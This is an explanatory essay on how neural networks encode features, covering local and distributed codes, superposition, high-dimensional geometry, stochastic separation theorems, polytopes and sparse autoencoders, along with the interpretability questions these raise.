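# Discrete and distributed representations in neural networks, and what assuming discreteness does to interpretability

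## What discrete and distributed codes are

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, and each number is the activity of one neuron, or unit. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and any meaning a neuron has comes from this process, not from an engineer's decision. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover these meanings.

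A network can hold information in a local code, where each neuron stands for one thing, or in a distributed code, where each thing is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Diagrams tend to show local codes because these are easier to draw and think about. For example, a diagram might have arrows running from circles labelled "ear" and "snout" to one labelled "dog". Trained networks often don't match these diagrams. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes cleanly interpretable neurons in vision networks but reports that they seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things.

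### A layer as a point, a neuron as a weighted sum

Suppose a layer has m neurons. Their activities on any one input form a vector x = (x₁, …, xₘ), which is a point in activation space, where each neuron has its own axis. In a large language model, this space has thousands of dimensions. In a simple layered network, the later layers depend on the input only through this vector, which is why Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, studies the whole vector rather than single neurons when information is distributed.

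A neuron in the next layer computes

a = ReLU(w·x + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each neuron in the layer below, and w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ. The bias b is a constant added to the sum. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets w and b, and anyone with a copy of the network can look them up, so w can look like a rule.

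### Three forms of the discreteness assumption

Whether that works depends on an assumption that comes in three forms. A person can hold any one of them without the others.

The claim of *separate units* is that each neuron has one meaning. If it held, weights would read like instructions. Take a neuron with weight 2 on a "floppy ear" neuron, 2 on a "snout" neuron, −3 on a "wheel" neuron, and a bias of −3. With an ear and a snout present the sum is 4 − 3 = 1 and the neuron fires. With only one of them it is −1, and a wheel drags it down further. So the neuron detects a dog's head, or something close to it. Elhage and colleagues argue that weights typically make sense only where they connect features that make sense, and that the early analyses of circuits in vision networks were possible for exactly this reason. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use.)

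That calculation also assumed *on-or-off values*, meaning that each unit is either active or not. If the ear neuron instead has the value 3 and the snout neuron 0, the sum is 6 − 3 = 3, so the neuron fires without a snout, and more strongly than before. If units were only ever on or off, an interpreter could replace every neuron with a logical statement and ignore how strongly it fires. With graded activity, "ear and snout" is an approximation that holds only over some range of values.

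The *finite list* claim is that a layer's activity is built from a finite list of separate features. It can be true even if the features don't each have their own neuron. An interpreter who had the list could examine the features one by one. Elhage and colleagues want such a list for safety reasons, because someone who could enumerate every feature in a model could argue that it has no circuit for deliberate deception, for example.

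### Two neurons, two features

A layer of two neurons is enough to show how weights become misleading when the code is distributed. In this example, feature 1 lies along the direction d₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and feature 2 along d₂ = (1, −1)/√2. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across the neurons. Both features involve both neurons, since feature 1 raises them equally and feature 2 raises the first while lowering the second.

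A later neuron with weights w = (1, 1) responds only to feature 1, because w·d₁ = √2 and w·d₂ = 0. Feature 2 raises one input and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Treating each unit as a separate feature would wrongly suggest that this neuron combines two features. It would also suggest that a neuron with weights (1, 0) responds to only one feature, since it takes input from only one unit. That neuron responds equally to both features, because its dot product with each direction is 1/√2.

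(Activity in this example can fall below zero, which the output of a ReLU cannot. Adding 1 to both neurons fixes that for feature strengths between 0 and 1, and the later neuron's bias can absorb the difference.)

The general rule follows from multiplying out. If activity is a sum of features at strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, each along its own direction, then

w·x = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

so a neuron's weight on a feature is w·d, the dot product of its weights with that feature's direction. The raw entries of w are weights on features only in the special case where every feature lies along a single neuron's axis.

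In some layers, there is no reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons. If nothing between a layer and the weights that follow acts on the neurons one at a time, we can rotate the layer's activation space and apply the opposite rotation to those weights without changing what the network computes. ReLU does act on neurons one at a time, and Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with ReLU has a "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with neurons during training, although they may not.

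### The linear representation hypothesis

The w·d rule assumes that features have directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is an empirical claim about trained networks. Elhage and colleagues divide it into two parts: activity decomposes into features that one can understand independently, and each feature corresponds to a direction. The features may be very complicated functions of the input, as long as their contributions to the activity simply add up.

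The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tried a similar sum on images. They fed a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture containing both, and found that the first two activity vectors added up to roughly the third. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten further examples, the match was well above a baseline for the network's activity but not for the raw pixels. Ten examples are few, and two objects in one scene may be a favourable case, but the result is surprising given the non-linear steps inside the network.

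Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions, from a strong version, that their computation consists entirely of operations on such directions. Smith considers the weak version well supported. Finding more directions is little evidence for the strong version, because a search for directions finds only the part of the network that fits. A long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model only if the strong version is true and each direction has a meaning people can grasp.

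A second ambiguity is that people often treat linear *representation* and linear *accessibility* as one claim. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes them. Linear representation means that a layer's activity x is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that for every feature, some set of weights w recovers its strength as w·x, to within a small error. A layer can have the first property without the second. Even when it has both, the weights that recover a feature need not point along the feature's own direction. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", so they read "cat" perfectly. Garg and colleagues show that an accurate reading depends on whether the weights for one feature are nearly perpendicular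 to the directions of the *other* features. Where they are not, the other features distort the reading, which is usually called interference.

### Coloured shapes in four codes

In the examples so far, there have been no more features than neurons. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described a set of codes for coloured shapes in which the number of features relative to neurons varies. Olah (2023) revisits these codes in *Distributed Representations* and asks what a neuron in the next layer could extract from each. The example has four shapes and four colours, which make sixteen items, and each neuron is either on or off.

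| Code | Neurons | On for one item | What one later neuron can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16, one per coloured shape | 1 | Any set of items at all |
| Semi-local | 8, four for colour and four for shape | 2 | Any colour, any shape, any single item, but not every set |
| Semi-distributed | 6, three for colour and three for shape | Varies | Any colour or shape, if only one of each is present |
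| Highly distributed | 4 | 0 to 4 | Any single item, but in general not a colour or a shape |

The local code is wasteful but very flexible. A later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles, if it has a positive weight on the two wanted neurons and zero on the rest. Olah warns that such a code can mislead researchers who use linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted to activity to detect a property. A probe for "red" would work perfectly here by adding up the four neurons for red things, even though the code has no "red" feature, only separate neurons for four items that happen to be red.

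In the semi-local code there is a "red" neuron, and adding a fifth shape takes one extra neuron, where the local code would need four. But the neuron for black circles and white triangles becomes impossible. Call its weights on black, white, circle and triangle p, q, r and s, and its threshold t. To respond only to those two combinations, it needs p + r and q + s to be above t, and p + s and q + r to be no higher than t. But each of those pairs adds up to p + q + r + s, which cannot be both more than 2t and no more than 2t. The code can also be ambiguous when two objects appear at once, because a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a red square beside a blue circle.

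In the semi-distributed code, Olah reads green as A + B and square as D + E, which fits a layout where neurons A, B and C encode colour and D, E and F encode shape. Because three neurons encode four colours, single neurons are polysemantic. A later neuron can still detect green with weights of 1 on A and B, −1 on C, and a threshold of 1.5, because no other pattern over those three neurons reaches the threshold. This fails when the network sees green together with a colour that turns on C, because the combined pattern looks like something other than green.

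Four on-or-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, so the highly distributed code can give each item its own pattern with none left over. Each neuron is on for eight items, which may have nothing in common. If 1100 and 0011 stand for red things, and 1010 and 0101 stand for blue things, no weighted sum can separate red from blue, by the same argument that ruled out the black circles and white triangles.

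### Composition and superposition

Olah thinks Thorpe's codes involve two different strategies, although they look like points on one scale, with fewer neurons and more of them active at each step. *Composition* represents an item by combining independent features, as the semi-local code does with colour and shape. *Superposition* represents more things than there are neurons, and the highly distributed code is the extreme case. The semi-distributed code uses some of each. In networks with graded activity, superposition means giving features directions that are not quite at right angles, so that the network can represent more features than it has neurons.

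The strategies compete for the same patterns, and m on-or-off neurons have only 2ᵐ of them. If n features can occur in any combination, the neurons must distinguish 2ⁿ combinations, so n can be at most m. If no two features ever occur together, the neurons must distinguish only n cases, so n can be as large as 2ᵐ. Eight neurons can therefore represent either eight features that combine freely or 256 features that never occur together.

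Most real features are somewhere in between. If at most two of 100 features are ever present at once, there are 5,051 possible situations (none, any one, or any pair). Thirteen neurons have 8,192 on-off patterns, enough to give each situation its own. Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, therefore leave room for superposition, although this count does not guarantee that a weighted sum can decode the result. Small trained networks do learn to use superposition when their features are sparse enough.

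Writers have credited distributed codes both with generalising well to new cases and with storing more than one thing per neuron. Olah attributes these benefits to different strategies, composition and superposition, and argues that more of one usually means less of the other. The difference matters greatly to an interpreter, because composition leaves a modest number of parts to learn even when they can combine in a very large number of ways. The two-neuron example above uses neither strategy. Both neurons help represent each feature, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and Olah considers such rotated codes distributed only in a trivial sense. That seems right about the geometry but less right about the practice of reading neurons one at a time, because a rotation alone is enough to make that method fail.

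### Dictionary learning

If a layer does represent its features as directions, someone still has to find them. Dictionary learning attempts this from activity alone: record x for a great many inputs, then look for a list of directions such that each x is close to a sum of a few of them. A standard way is to choose directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ that make

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

as small as possible over all the inputs. The squared part measures how badly the sum reproduces the activity. The other part grows with the total strength of the features, and so favours explanations that use few of them, with λ setting the balance.

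Without a preference for few active features, the activity doesn't determine a unique set of feature strengths once directions outnumber neurons. For example, three directions spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce identical activity. Preferring few features selects (1, 0, 0), which is correct if the features are sparse.

The method is older than large language models. Klindt and colleagues trace it and its relatives back through decades of work on word vectors. In a 2015 study they describe, people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group drawn from one dimension of the vectors. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with sparse ones. A sparse autoencoder, the most common form today, is a small network that applies the method to another network's activity.

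Dictionary learning drops the separate-units claim but depends heavily on the finite list. It returns a list whatever the layer contains, and the researcher usually fixes the length in advance, so getting a list back is no evidence that the network uses one. In an example from Smith, close to Thorpe's, a model represents three colours and three shapes as six features. A large enough dictionary may learn nine entries instead, one for each coloured shape. Every entry would be easy to name, but the list would not show how the model combines colour and shape.

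### Connectionists and grandmother cells

Psychologists and neuroscientists were debating these codes decades before anyone studied the inner workings of language models. Today's definitions of local and distributed codes go back to Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a founding text of connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. They granted that local codes are the most straightforward choice and the easiest to understand. Their case for distributed codes rested largely on generalisation. If a network with a distributed code learns that chimpanzees like onions, many of its connections change slightly. The pattern for gorillas overlaps with the pattern for chimpanzees, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. A code with a separate chimpanzee unit needs some extra mechanism to get the same effect.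 They also warned that people who build local networks by hand may feel they understand them because they put in every connection, but that "this understanding can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

The nickname "grandmother cell" for the extreme local position dates from around 1969, when Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT a comic story about cells that respond only to one's mother, and then moved on to grandmother cells. For years, people mainly cited the idea to argue against it. Interest revived in the 2000s, when recordings from patients showed single neurons responding to many different pictures of one celebrity and to the celebrity's written name. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts that science writers announced the discovery of the grandmother cell, but Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the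 recordings, did not believe that these were grandmother cells as originally conceived.

Some researchers defend the idea of grandmother cells. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, restates a much-debated 2009 paper's argument that some neurons each code for one *familiar* category, such as a known face, word or object. On this account, such a neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and recognition happens when its activity passes a threshold.

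Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that a code is local or distributed only relative to some set of things. Their example is a model of reading with units for letters and, above them, units for words. The letter units are local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is used for many words. Plaut and McClelland also separated activity from knowledge. Deleting the unit for "time" removes the model's knowledge of that word, so the knowledge is in one place. But an input such as "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue" as well as its own, so recordings of activity are not enough to establish where the knowledge is.

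They also doubted that anyone could show that a neuron responds to only "one thing". In one study they discuss, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces, but it might have responded to other faces that weren't tested. From the celebrity recordings, Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated that a familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons in that part of the brain, or about two million, and that each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 objects.

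The sharpest disagreement was over what a single unit would represent. Plaut and McClelland argued that nobody has a neuron for a particular tulip on the dining table or for this morning's toast. If units stand for classes instead, they argued, then however narrow the classes are, there will be finer distinctions that sometimes matter and that one unit cannot express. Bowers answers that the theory predicts a unit for tulips in general, and one for a particular tulip only if the person can tell it from others. Other active neurons at lower levels could account for the vividness of a particular flower. This answers the objection that there are too few neurons to have one for every object. It is a weaker answer to the objection about finer distinctions, because if the other neurons encode them, the flower as a whole has a distributed code. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, had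 already called these two terms a poor way to classify neural codes.

Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith (2011), in *Neural representations of compositional structures*, showed that whether a neuron looks local or distributed can depend heavily on what it is tested with. They simulated neurons whose input current is a weighted sum plus a constant, much like w·x + b, with the weights pointing in a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Symbols such as TRIANGLE and COLOUR were random vectors in the same space. When the tests covered only shapes, one neuron fired only for TRIANGLE, as a local unit would. With the same weights, it fired for COLOUR when the tests covered categories, and for nearly all the objects, at different rates, when they covered whole coloured objects.

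Stewart and colleagues then destroyed 5,000 such neurons in order, starting with the ones most closely tuned to the item on display. Accuracy did not fall noticeably until about half were gone. They had built the distributed code into the simulation, so its results are not evidence of what brains or trained networks do. But they show that a neuron can look perfectly selective in an experiment even if the network could do without it.

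## What mathematics says about a neuron with many inputs

Textbooks often draw a neuron as a straight line across a plane. The axes are the neuron's two inputs, each point is an input pattern, and the neuron is active for points on one side of the line. This drawing represents the computation correctly. A ReLU neuron computes ReLU(w·x + b), which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the inputs. The line consists of the points where w·x + b = 0, and the weight vector w is perpendicular to it. Activity is zero on one side of the line and grows in proportion to distance from the line on the other. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with n inputs it becomes a hyperplane, a flat boundary of n − 1 dimensions that divides the input space into two half-spaces.

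The drawing is a poor guide to quantities, though. In a plane, two unrelated directions usually overlap a lot, a neuron tuned to one pattern also fires for many others, and the number of regions grows slowly as neurons are added. All three change when a neuron has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the cosine is u·v.

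Suppose u and v are unit vectors pointing in random directions in n dimensions. No direction is special, so we can rotate the space until v lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all n coordinates of u add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/n. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√n. For n = 2 this is 0.71, and for n = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model, it is 0.036.

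*Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) traces this result to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used it to describe the velocities of gas molecules. The paper also gives a geometric version. If we call any direction on a high-dimensional sphere "north", nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator. This is true whichever direction we choose, which is impossible to picture in three dimensions.

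### How many directions fit

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions that are exactly perpendicular. It can have room for far more if small overlaps are acceptable. For a single random pair, Gorban and Tyukin give the bound

P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−nε²/2).

N random directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by ε or more is less than N²·exp(−nε²/2). This expected number is below 1 if N is no larger than exp(nε²/4). Some choice of N directions must then have no such pairs, because otherwise the average would be at least 1. So at least about exp(nε²/4) directions fit with every pairwise cosine smaller than ε.

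For n = 4,096, the width of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this gives about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1. Doubling the tolerance raises the number to the fourth power, so ε = 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷.

The formula gives weak results in smaller spaces. For n = 768 and ε = 0.1 it gives only 7 directions, although 768 exactly perpendicular ones exist. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, finds the same weakness in the classical Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which, applied directly, guarantees just 13 directions in 768 dimensions even when cosines can be as large as a third. Upper limits are also loose. Luisto compares areas on the sphere to get a ceiling of about 10¹³⁴ directions at ε = 0.1, but the same method gives about 10¹¹⁷ for exactly perpendicular directions, where the true maximum is 768. From simulations, Luisto estimates that between a thousand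 and a hundred thousand directions are achievable at ε = 0.1.

These counts show that a layer has room for the finite list to have more entries than the layer has neurons, but not that a network has such a list or that later neurons could read it without interference.

### Selective neurons without a local code

Near-perpendicularity also affects how selective a neuron can be. Suppose every input pattern has length 1, so it lies on the unit sphere, and we tune a neuron to one pattern by using that pattern as its weights. The neuron's weighted sum for any input is then the cosine of the angle between the input and the chosen pattern, which reaches its maximum of 1 when they are identical. If we set the threshold at half the maximum, the neuron fires for every input within 60 degrees of the chosen pattern.

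In a plane, that range covers 120 of the 360 degrees, so the neuron fires for a third of all random points. The bound above includes both positive and negative cosines, and the neuron fires only for positive ones, so half the bound applies. For n = 100 and ε = 0.5, that half is exp(−12.5), or fewer than 4 in a million, and the exact share is even smaller.

| Number of inputs | Standard deviation of the cosine | Random points that make the neuron fire |
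|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 0.32 | About 6 in 100 |
| 100 | 0.10 | About 5 in 100 million |
| 768 | 0.036 | Fewer than 1 in 10⁴¹ |

The *stochastic separation theorems* extend this from one chosen pattern to every pattern in a large random set. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) shows that if we pick 2.7 million random points from a 100-dimensional ball, then with probability above 99%, for every point there is a hyperplane that separates it from all the others.

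The proof starts from the fact that a random point in such a ball almost certainly lies near the surface. If we cut a ball of radius 1 at right angles to the line from the centre to the point, at a distance r from the centre, the piece beyond the cut fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(1 − r²). The piece therefore holds at most ½(1 − r²)^(n/2) of the volume. With r = 1/√2 and n = 100, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. There are about 7 × 10¹² ordered pairs of points, so the chance that any point falls in another's piece is at most about 0.3%. The separating weights come directly from the point, with no training.

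Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2017), in *High-dimensional brain*, applied the theorems to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, where many input fibres converge on single cells. Their model neuron fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They concluded, without assuming anything about how the surrounding neurons are organised, that such a neuron can be extremely selective. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, proposed this geometry as a deep reason why brains contain anything like grandmother cells.

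If they are right, selective neurons should be common, and a very selective neuron is not by itself evidence of a discrete code. In the example above, every pattern involves all 100 inputs, so the neuron's input is fully distributed. Yet an experimenter who presented a million random patterns would probably find that the neuron fired for only one of them. Recordings of a neuron that responds to one face out of 27 are even weaker evidence of a discrete code.

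A neuron can be highly selective and still be polysemantic. Suppose four patterns of length 1 are perpendicular to one another, and a neuron's weights are their sum divided by 2. The weight vector then has length 1, and its cosine with each pattern is exactly ½. With 100 inputs and a threshold just below ½, the neuron fires for all four unrelated patterns and for at most a few in a million random ones. As more patterns are added, the neuron has to become less selective, because its response to each of m perpendicular patterns is only 1/√m. With 25 patterns, the threshold must fall to 0.2, and the neuron fires for about 2% of random points.

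The celebrity neurons were striking both because they were selective and because they responded to a written name as well as to pictures. The theorems do not explain why such different inputs belong together. Gorban and Tyukin show that a neuron can easily pick out a group of patterns if the patterns overlap, so earlier processing must have given the pictures and the name overlapping patterns. This grouping reveals more about what the brain has learned than the neuron's lack of response to other inputs.

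### Whether real activity meets the conditions

The original theorems assume independent random points, either spread evenly through a ball or drawn from a cube with independent coordinates, but real data are not like this. Kůrková raised the problem in a published comment, and Geoffrey Hinton wrote to Gorban that real distributions are "extremely non-random". *Symphony of high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2019) acknowledges the problem but argues that the theorems need neither independence nor uniformity. Their main condition is that "sets of small volume should not have a high probability", so the data must not pile up in tiny parts of the space. Where they do, the paper suggests treating the crowded part separately with non-linear methods and using linear methods for the rest.

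In some language models, the vectors for different tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to point in similar directions. Luisto measured the cosines between the vectors that several small models assign to tokens before considering context. Random vectors in 768 dimensions would have a mean cosine of 0, but the mean was 0.27 for GPT-2 and 0.53 for DistilBERT. In DistilBERT, more than half of all pairs had a cosine above 0.5. If its vectors were scaled to length 1, a neuron tuned to one token with a threshold at half the maximum would on average fire for more than half of the vocabulary. In the table above, the share for 768 inputs was less than 1 in 10⁴¹. The similarity varies between models, however, and the mean cosine for RoBERTa's base version was only 0.02.

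Vectors are similarly crowded after the model has processed context. According to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), two random activity vectors from the same layer of a modern language model often have a cosine above 0.5. The paper models each vector as a shared mean μ plus random variation. If the two parts have the same length, the cosine between two vectors is about ½, because only the shared parts overlap. Crowding varies greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the token vectors of six recent large models and reports about 60 times more crowding in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most crowded model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) warns that some earlier conclusions about crowding depended on fragile measures.

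A neuron can subtract a shared mean using its bias, since w·(x − μ) + b equals w·x + (b − w·μ). Clusters are harder to remove. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021), from the same research programme as the theorems, states that data with a rich cluster structure violate even the weaker condition about small volumes. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) notes that a network's representations of images from one class are not uniformly distributed, and that the theorems do not apply directly to separating two real datasets.

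The theorems still have some relevance to real networks. Gorban and Tyukin tested the idea on a network that detects pedestrians, using vectors of 2,000 numbers taken from it. A single weighted sum could remove several false detections without harming the network's performance, although the results got worse as they tried to remove more errors. This is roughly what the theory predicts for separating a few unrelated points and then a larger group.

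The n in the formulas should also not simply be the number of neurons, because activity in a layer of 768 neurons might vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of independent ways is called the layer's intrinsic dimension. If it were only ten, and activity were spread evenly over those ten dimensions, the half-maximum neuron would fire for about 6% of inputs. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found that intrinsic dimension changes from layer to layer. All five language models studied had a distinct span of layers where it was high, and representations first became useful for other tasks in those same layers. Arguments from high-dimensional geometry may therefore apply better to some layers than to others.

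### Regions cut by many neurons

Each ReLU neuron in a layer has its own boundary, and together these boundaries cut the input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but in a space with at least as many dimensions as neurons, each new hyperplane can cut every existing region in two. A layer of 768 neurons with 768 inputs can therefore create 2⁷⁶⁸ regions, or more than 10²³¹. According to earlier studies reviewed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), trained networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum.

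*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using these regions, or polytopes, to interpret networks. Inside one polytope, no neuron switches on or off. Each active neuron contributes its weighted sum and each inactive one contributes zero, so the whole network reduces to a single set of weighted sums plus constants. The paper labels each polytope with a spline code, a list of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. Neighbouring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is on, so they usually treat their inputs in similar ways. The paper therefore describes a feature as a group of neighbouring polytopes.

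The pattern of on and off neurons determines which weighted sums the network computes, but the result still depends on the graded values in those sums.

Black and colleagues were partly motivated by a problem with treating features as directions. Making an activity vector longer can change what a ReLU network recognises, though it would not in a purely linear network. When they scaled up the activity produced by a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. A direction may therefore have a stable meaning only over some range of lengths, and they hoped polytope boundaries would mark the limits of that range.

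They tested the idea on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2. Grouping similar activity vectors mostly produced groups with one clear meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping the spline codes also worked, which is mildly surprising because the codes leave out how strongly each neuron fires. Neither result is strong evidence that polytopes are the right unit, because any fairly smooth network should treat nearby points alike. The meaningful directions they looked for in the same layers also mostly had a single meaning, even across many polytopes.

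In a more specific test, Black and colleagues compared pairs of images from the same class with pairs from different classes. For each pair, they counted how many neurons switched on or off between the two activity vectors and divided by the distance between the vectors. This measure of boundary density was slightly higher for pairs from different classes. The difference grew towards the network's output and was absent in an untrained network, so training must have produced it.

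The results only partly supported the hope about the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. Boundaries were densest about halfway between an activity vector and zero, but when the researchers made vectors longer, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries. They were unsure whether the polytope view's advantages outweighed its drawbacks, since it replaces directions that apply everywhere with ones that apply only locally, and they had no way to break a region down into features that could be understood separately.

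Layer normalisation raises a further objection. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, this step rescales the activity vector to a roughly fixed length before each block reads it. Rescaling does not affect a feature that is a direction, but it can move the vector across the boundary of a feature that is a region. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) and bias −1 is active for the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1. If an unrelated feature adds 1.73 to the third coordinate, the length becomes 2, and rescaling to 1 gives about (0.4, 0.3, 0.87). The neuron switches off, although it has no weight on the coordinate that changed. A network that stored meaning in regions would have to compensate for this whenever other features appeared or disappeared, so normalisation should favour storing meaning in directions.

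The objection does not rule out the polytope view. If every boundary passes through zero, rescaling a vector never moves it across a boundary, so regions behave much like directions. Each layer is also still non-linear after normalisation, and an explanation that ignores this will be incomplete.

Polytopes may also be much too small. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activity vectors for two prompts after a language model's first layer, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and measured how the output changed. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". For prompts with different meanings, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The path seemed to cross one boundary that mattered, yet hundreds or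 thousands of units in the last layer switched between positive and negative along the way.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts *stable regions*. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, while the outputs of models with random weights changed almost evenly along the path. The pattern also appeared in several other model families, but not in Gemma. None of the three claims describes this kind of discreteness, in which the activity can take any value along the path but the model's response falls into a few nearly constant types. An interpreter who looked at individual neurons or polytopes would miss it.

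### Which inputs a sparse autoencoder's units select

The same geometry applies to sparse autoencoders, whose units also threshold a weighted sum. People often describe such a unit as a direction but interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a concept as a set of examples and examines when a unit's active region can match that set.

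A single ReLU unit selects a half-space. It can separate a concept from everything else only if the *convex hull* of the concept, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all its examples, does not touch the convex hull of the other examples. Several units that must all be active select the overlap of their half-spaces. They can isolate a concept if its convex hull contains none of the other examples and none come arbitrarily close to it. For example, two units can isolate medium-sized things on a line that runs from small to large, though one unit cannot. No number of units combined in this way can isolate a ring from the points in its centre, because the ring's convex hull contains those points.

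These conditions explain the failure of the four-neuron code in which 1100 and 0011 are red and 1010 and 0101 are blue. The line between the two red patterns and the line between the two blue ones cross at (½, ½, ½, ½), so no single unit can separate the colours. But the line between the red patterns contains no blue pattern, so a combination of units can. One unit could be active when x₁ − x₂ is below ½ and another when x₂ − x₁ is below ½. Only the red patterns activate both. Each unit also responds to one of the blue patterns, so two polysemantic units can together separate the colours exactly.

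Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in trained sparse autoencoders too. They scored how well a region matched a concept using F1, which reaches 1 when the region contains all of the concept's examples and nothing else. For a cluster of points surrounded by other clusters, the score rose from 0.41 with one ReLU unit to 0.89 with seven.

Many sparse autoencoders use a Top-K rule instead, which keeps only the k units with the highest scores and sets the others to zero. Whether a unit is active then depends on the other units' scores, so the region of inputs that activate it can have dents or even consist of separate pieces. Across ten classes of photographs and five ratings of written reviews, 12 of the 15 concepts reached their best score with a single Top-K unit. This is not clear evidence for separate units, because a unit can have one clear meaning while other units' scores determine some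 of the boundaries of its region.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that language-model activity clusters around a mean direction in every layer and model tested. For a unit to be active on only a few inputs, its weights have to be nearly perpendicular to that mean. A unit's orientation therefore partly reflects the requirement that it fire rarely, not only the feature someone later reads from it.

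A good geometric fit may not match human categories. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B and looked for units that represent the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. The unit's region roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The region for "b" also covered "getBean" and "listBox".

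### From random points to trained networks

Random geometry is most useful as a baseline. Before treating a neuron's selectivity as a discovery, a researcher can check how selective a neuron with the same intrinsic dimension would be for random patterns. Untrained networks can also serve as a baseline. Boundaries that are denser between classes, and outputs that jump between stable regions, are informative because networks with random weights lack them.

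The theorems do not determine how much of its capacity a trained network uses. A layer with 4,096 neurons could represent 500 features or 50,000, and the counting bound is compatible with both. The bound also treats all pairs of directions alike, whereas training might place related features close together and keep apart only those that often occur at the same time. The separation theorems show that suitable weights exist for picking out a pattern, but not that any neuron in the network has those weights or that later layers depend on the result. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that their own theorems concern what units can represent, not what training will find.

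## Small artificial networks whose features are known in advance

High-dimensional geometry gives a layer room for many more features than neurons, but training may not use it. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the true features to compare an interpretation with. Researchers therefore build small networks, called toy models, and train them on data generated from features they chose. If an analysis suggests that a direction represents feature 7, they can check whether it does. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers can measure superposition exactly only in such networks.

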